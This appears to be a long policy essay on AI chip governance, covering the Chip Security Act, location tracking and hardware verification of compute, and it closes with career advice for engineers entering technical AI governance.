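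Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the March text. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which a site could anticipate, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. It also gives the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so these might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both points follow from the wording. A useful provision that has attracted less attention would make companies report evidence of tampering and any failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. Without such a duty, a smuggler could defeat a ping system by leaving the chip disconnected.

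The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It has also argued that rushed security features could damage trust in American chips abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

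Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says he heard something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this is one lawmaker's account, that Foster himself said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm.

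Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than the anecdote. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call tracking untested, since a method that works for cooperative customers may not work on smugglers.

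Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any mandatory location feature gives hackers another way in. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause they quote says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It does not ban one. Still, a chip that only signs a number and sends it back gives an attacker much less to exploit than a chip that obeys remote commands to stop.

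### What the chips computed

Finding out what a chip has been doing is much harder than finding the chip. Ansari reviewed the proposals and grouped them into 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, then rated each by its most advanced publicly documented version. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The monitoring mechanisms scored as follows:

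| Mechanism | What it can show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasive ones |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running a large computing load | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
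| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |

Even the deployable mechanisms leave a lot of doubt. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. But if one job in a hundred is AI training and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, then out of 1,000 jobs it would flag nine or ten of the ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. A flag is therefore enough reason to ask questions, but not to accuse anyone. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

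On-chip metering would count a chip's operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but its engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip that each check for a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a percent of an H100. A third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but security then depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher.

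A count of operations still doesn't show what they were for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints match the declared runs. They could also recompute short stretches of a run to see whether the declared data and code produce those weights.

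Inspectors can combine this with simple accounting. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 30% of their peak speed perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer can prove only a training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it has to explain the other 1.7 × 10^25. It will often say that the chips were serving customers, and this will often be true, since inference takes up most AI compute. A scheme that can verify training but not inference would therefore leave most of the total unverified.

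Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into chips, are the least mature. The review cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such features, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years.

Heim urged caution about hardware-enabled mechanisms in a 2024 blog post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. He advised governments to decide first what they wanted to be assured of, because a simpler measure, such as reports from cloud companies, might be enough. He also warned that people can defeat protections on hardware in their possession, and that new features take years to matter because older chips stay in use. The warning about older chips applies fully to metering, but less to location checks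 if chipmakers can add them to existing chips through software. The warning about physical possession still applies to all of these mechanisms, as Tee and Happel's concern about stolen keys illustrates.

Ansari's review addresses the problem of physical possession by recommending chips that show evidence of tampering, a less demanding goal than making them tamper-proof. Modest defences may deter a company with a business to protect, but a state with a good laboratory can probably open any enclosure eventually. The review compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors seal containers of nuclear material. Anyone can cut a seal, but it is difficult to put it back so that the next inspector doesn't notice.

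This standard is sensible, but it only works if inspectors return in time. If a prohibited training run takes 90 days and inspectors visit once a year, they may not find the broken seal until long after somebody has copied the finished model elsewhere.

### Agreements between states

The United States can impose location checks on American chips without China's consent. Beijing denounced the chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty would need both governments to agree to the checks, and each would assume the other might cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can verify them.

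In RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, including Heim, describe six largely independent layers of verification that states could use. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. The layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six about 5% of the time. That chance would be higher if a single flaw could defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

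Nuclear arms control works in a similar way. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged declarations of their forces twice a year, allowed each other up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and watched each other by satellite. Declarations are useful even from a state that might lie, because they give inspectors specific claims to check.

Random inspection also carries over to AI chips, and it requires little work. If 1% of the entries in a state's chip declaration are false, perhaps because the chips are somewhere else, the chance that 300 randomly chosen entries are all true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, whether the state has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. This works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and the state can't predict it.

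Small violations take more effort to find. One percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, more than the roughly 760 H100s that the US remote-access rule treats as significant. Inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting 100 false entries. A single false entry may be a clerical error, so finding one starts an investigation.

Sampling can only test what is on the list. In the 1980s Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material while running a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a protocol giving inspectors broader access. A state could likewise declare 100,000 chips honestly and hide 50,000 others. Inspectors would have to look for the hidden chips using satellite and infrared images, electricity use, informants and factory records. The chip register that Sastry and colleagues discuss could show how many were missing. Rehman notes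 that the March text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't require it to.

Other parts of the nuclear comparison fail. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium, so a treaty could limit new training runs much more reliably than it could remove existing models. The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year, and the limits in an AI treaty would have to fall with it, whereas the amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Finally, the same data centre can serve a hospital and train a weapons model on the same day, so inspectors would have to examine a lot of legitimate and commercially secret work to find the few violations.

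States may not have long to build all this. Ansari argues that hardware-level verification is practical only while a few companies control advanced chip manufacturing, and that this period may last about as long as the mechanisms take to develop and spread. By the estimate above, developing and spreading them will take between five and a half and eight years from when chip firms begin.

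## Why governing bodies need engineers, and how engineers enter the field

Even if chip firms build such mechanisms, officials will have to specify them and judge whether they work, which is one reason to bring engineers into government. The full argument has three premises: rules fail when their technical details are wrong, governing institutions have too few people who can catch the mistakes, and engineers can provide the missing expertise. *Technical governance*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on socially useful work, makes roughly this argument. The first premise has much better evidence than the second.

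### The chip rule of October 2022

The career review's main example is the first broad US rule on AI chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It restricted a chip only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and exchanged data with other chips at "600 Gbyte/s or more" (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

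The second condition was sensible because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Fast connections therefore make a chip suitable for data centres and supercomputers (Fortune, 2023). A gaming card can be fast on its own but poor at exchanging results with other chips.

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. Its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that Nvidia and other companies reduced the connection speed of their chips for China without changing peak processing performance. The A800 was therefore as fast as the A100 at calculation but met only one of the rule's two conditions, so the rule did not cover it.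 Nvidia said production had started in the third quarter, so the altered chip was ready at about the time the rule appeared. The company later sold a version of its next chip, the H100, with the same change as the H800.

An analyst told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data centre using thousands of chips together. The size of the downgrade depends on how long the chips spend waiting for one another's data. If waiting takes up 15% of a training run on A100s, then on A800s, which have two-thirds of the connection speed, the waiting takes 50% longer and the whole run takes 7.5% longer. Engineers can shorten the delay by letting chips calculate while data is in transit. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800s.

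The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed the rule in October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that connection speed would no longer count. A chip now fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density, which is processing speed relative to the chip's area. The density threshold keeps companies from evading the controls by splitting one fast chip into two smaller ones, because each half has half the speed but the same density. BIS also required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the thresholds, and gave the government 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

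This is good evidence that technical details decide whether a rule works, but weaker evidence that the government had nobody to ask. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but that national security required it to act quickly. It says it worked with them "extensively" on the revised thresholds afterwards. Haste may explain the mistake as well as ignorance does. Still, an agency in a hurry especially benefits from having its own engineers, who could assess within a day what Nvidia would sell next under a proposed threshold. The committees also include people from the companies that BIS regulates, who may have little reason to point out a gap.

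A rule can also fail by requiring something that nobody knows how to do. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research. Under the EU's AI Act, training data for high-risk systems should have "appropriate statistical properties" and developers should pay attention to bias, but researchers have no agreed technical definition of fairness. The 2023 US order required companies to report large training runs when the government had no way to check whether one was under way. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", but no known method makes a model follow chosen values every time.

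### How large the shortage is

The position paper acknowledges that there is "little empirical evidence" on how well prepared governments are. Its main figure is that less than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65% went to companies and more than 25% stayed in academia. Those numbers come from a 2017 publication and don't show how many government posts stayed empty. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders thought their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. But an agency that lacks the staff to use AI well may still have enough staff to regulate it.

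Most of the remaining evidence is testimony and job openings. 80,000 Hours reports far more open roles than qualified people, without giving a count. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris in 2023, Heim described a lack of technical talent in think tanks, governments and AI companies. These sources aren't independent, because Heim commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours review and on an earlier overview of the field by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and governance. Heim, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot also all want more people to join the field. There may well be a shortage of qualified people, but vacancies alone don't prove it, because a government that pays much less than industry will have trouble filling posts however many engineers could do the job.

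The field has also grown since the most pessimistic accounts were written. BlueDot Impact's overview estimated that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time staff were doing technical governance work aimed at large-scale AI risks, then raised its guess to 18 to 25 in April 2023. Two years later Heim estimated that 200 or 300 people had come to one conference in Washington, although FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025) says only "over 150". Conference guests aren't full-time workers, so these figures can't be used to measure how fast the field grew, but a 2023 claim that few people work in it needs newer evidence.

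A regulator needs people who understand the particular system in front of them and have the time and independence to question its maker, so headcount is probably the wrong measure. Reuel, Soder and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two fatal crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration had engineers, but they did not fully understand the flight-control software, and the agency classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and pressure from industry contributed.

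### Objections to relying on engineers

Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, thinks governments already defer too much to technologists. His best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report covered in detail how to run the resource, but had only two paragraphs on whether the cost of computing kept smaller players out, which was the problem the resource was meant to solve. That is a question for economists, and Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that in most cases it did not. His reading of the market looks doubtful for frontier models, whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the task force should still have examined the question.

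He does say, however, that most governance structures have too little technical capacity, and he objects to giving technologists sole charge. The chip rule suggests a reasonable division of labour. Engineers have no special authority on whether to restrict China's access to AI chips, which is a question of foreign policy. But a diplomat will probably choose the wrong property of a chip to measure, because that is a technical question.

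Jamie B, a former machine-learning engineer who moved into governance, doubts that the work needs much technical knowledge. For instance, a policymaker can read a few papers on watermarking to learn what it does and that no reliable version exists yet, and would learn little more by building one. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, reporting that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough to be valuable in Washington.

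This is true of advisers but not of the people they depend on, who have to write the watermarking papers and test whether the marks survive editing. For the chip rule, a few days' reading would teach an official that connection speed matters for training, but judging how little a developer would lose from a one-third cut takes experience of large training runs. If Jamie B is right about most jobs, there are more suitable candidates than the talk of scarcity implies, and many engineers who consider themselves underqualified should apply.

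A different objection is that governance has plenty of ideas and too few people advocating for them. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts that began partly as a fundraiser for its author's advocacy group, estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate and calls that ratio backwards. It argues that policy ideas almost never overcome opposition and inertia unless somebody campaigns for them.

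*Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, by an author at the AI research group Transluce, replies that the obstacle is often technical. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. The paper argues that voters and politicians already want to regulate AI but lack a way to measure it. An engineer who moves into politics also gives up an unusual skill to compete with experienced professionals. Transluce builds measurement tools, so the author has as much of a stake in the answer as the advocates do.

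Each side is right about different policies. Timing checks on the location of chips are cheap and largely ready, but they have been pending in Congress for more than a year, so another advocate would probably help more than another paper. Nobody has built a mechanism for metering what chips compute, so campaigning can't bring one into force yet. An engineer choosing between research and advocacy should therefore look at what is holding up the policy.

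### Heim's account of the work, and his advice

Heim divides technical governance into three parts in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025), a talk at the Washington conference. The talk drew on a piece he wrote roughly a year earlier, in which he tried to define the field. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* recommended a blog post of his on the subject in early 2024.

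The work starts with finding out what is happening. Heim began by measuring the compute used to train AI systems, which was growing exponentially. More recently, he and colleagues published a database of more than 700 supercomputers that shows, among other things, how ownership is divided between universities and companies. These measurements don't determine what anybody should do, but in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim says an exponential trend is the sign that it is time to alert policymakers.

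Analysts then use such findings to inform policy. For example, if training needs more and more electricity, it matters whether China can connect new power stations faster than the United States, and where American law would allow a data centre to be built quickly. Finally, engineers build mechanisms for carrying out policies. Heim's highlight of the conference was watching people bring in chips and demonstrate working devices.

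He especially wanted engineers to work on verification. The public mostly trusts AI companies to do what they say, which he argued may be acceptable for now but not in the long run. States will also need ways to check one another before they can agree on anything. He said that trusting mathematics is sometimes better than trusting people, but added that being a "good AI system" is "not a technical property". A test can usefully establish that a model scores 50% on a scale where 100% would be dangerous, but people still have to decide what counts as dangerous and whether 50% is low enough.

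Heim told the engineers in the audience that they could change policy in Washington, where an important problem can go unaddressed because nobody has done the analysis. A newcomer can make a difference with careful numbers, a workable proposal or an overlooked legal route. He thought there were still too few such people, and cited the confusion over DeepSeek, whose results he considered fairly predictable.

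His own career explains some of this confidence. Heim was a hardware engineer who assumed at first that he could contribute to AI only by making better chips, which seemed harmful. When he noticed how much compute mattered and found almost nobody studying it, he thought he must be wrong. He pursued the subject anyway, worked on it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and was at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025. In the 2023 interview he urges people not to conclude that a topic is unimportant just because nobody covers it. That was excellent advice when the field had a couple of dozen people, but now that it has hundreds, a newcomer should check more carefully whether somebody has already tried.

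Heim's other advice in the interview is less dated. He recommends learning the technical side first because he thinks governance is easier to pick up later. He advises engineers to keep their way of solving problems but be less attached to their speciality, since a compiler engineer who moves into governance will not be writing compilers. Knowledge of AI chips and large training clusters is especially useful, because policymakers need numbers that companies keep confidential. He says much of his own work has been translating between engineers and policy people. As an exercise, he suggests taking a list of chip specifications and deciding where to set an export threshold to slow a race between countries. Trying this in September 2022 might have helped someone anticipate the A800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits the US set that October.

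### Who employs engineers

Think tanks and research institutes suit people who like to choose a question and publish the answer. Current work on chip tracking, such as CSET's 2026 comparison of inspections and pings, involves engineering, cost modelling, and explaining the results to congressional staff. At the 2025 conference, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presented work on verification, and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI discussed why testing a new AI capability is expensive even when the capability will soon be cheap.

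Independent evaluators do more hands-on work with models. Cost is one of their main problems. According to *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests, because it has to pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison, run many trials and read the results to see why a model failed. Transluce is developing Docent, software to speed up that analysis. If Docent succeeds, regulators could demand thorough tests from many more developers.

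AI companies employ engineers to secure model weights, test for dangerous capabilities and apply their safety policies. One current project is measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's staff worked on this before METR examined it. Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and may be able to stop a bad decision early. But the employer decides how much of that evidence anyone else sees. 80,000 Hours tells readers to study its separate review of jobs at AI companies before they apply.

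Government bodies differ a good deal in what they need:

- **The UK AI Security Institute** tests advanced models, does basic safety research and shares information with other governments. Reuel, Soder and colleagues describe it as an early attempt to build a body of evidence on which governments could base rules.
- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which produces technical standards and benchmarks. Its central difficulty is that without tests others can reproduce, each developer largely decides how to measure its own models.
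- **The Bureau of Industry and Security** writes and enforces the chip controls. Its rule of November 2026 on remote access raises new technical questions, such as when linked data centres add up to "significant" compute.
- **The EU AI Office** oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. It has to judge whether a provider's tests reflect the state of the art, and it looked for technical expertise in its first round of hiring.

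80,000 Hours expects many new regulatory jobs for hardware specialists in the next few years. Engineers with a security clearance can also work on intelligence projects, often through contractors.

### Routes into the work

Fellowships are a common way in because they let an engineer try the work before giving up another career. In 2023, Heim described GovAI's fellowships as three-month programmes, held in summer and winter, that paired newcomers with researchers on a joint project. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offered a paid fellowship that people could do mostly remotely. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service helps technical people move into US policy jobs. Length, eligibility and the number of places can change with each intake, so applicants should check the current call.

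Engineers with relevant experience can apply directly. 80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific question, such as how to secure model weights, can make someone credible even without a long CV.

Courses are shorter and mainly help people decide whether to enter the field. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course takes six days full time, or longer part time. Admission is selective, and the course is meant for people seriously considering the field. Former participants have gone on to RAND, CSET, GovAI and CAISI, though a selective course would probably have some successful graduates even if it taught them little.

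Engineers can also contribute without changing jobs. Reuel, Soder and colleagues suggest joining a standards body, serving on an advisory panel or answering a government's request for comments. Commenting takes the least time and can still influence policy. BIS received only 43 relevant comments, covering 78 topics, on its 2022 chip rule, and it cited public comments among its reasons for changing the thresholds.

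### What it costs

Lower pay is the most obvious drawback of policy work. AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments, think tanks or other policy organisations do, and the gap widens with seniority. Heim said in 2023 that many technologists who went to Congress on fellowships did not stay, because the alternatives were so comfortable. Reuel, Soder and colleagues warn that policy work can also slow academics' progress towards tenure.

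Jobs are also less secure when they depend on government funding, short contracts or political appointments. The position paper cited the US government's National AI Talent Surge as a sign that governments were recruiting. That programme came from the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

Some US government jobs require citizenship, and many in defence and intelligence require a security clearance, which is slow and hard to get. Non-citizens can work for most think tanks and evaluators, but they may not get access to the most sensitive work.

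Many of these jobs involve less engineering than their titles suggest. An engineer may spend most of the week writing memos, attending meetings and explaining the same chip specification to different officials. 80,000 Hours reports that some people find this frustrating and others prefer it to full-time engineering. A fellowship or a short project lets an engineer try this kind of work without a long commitment.
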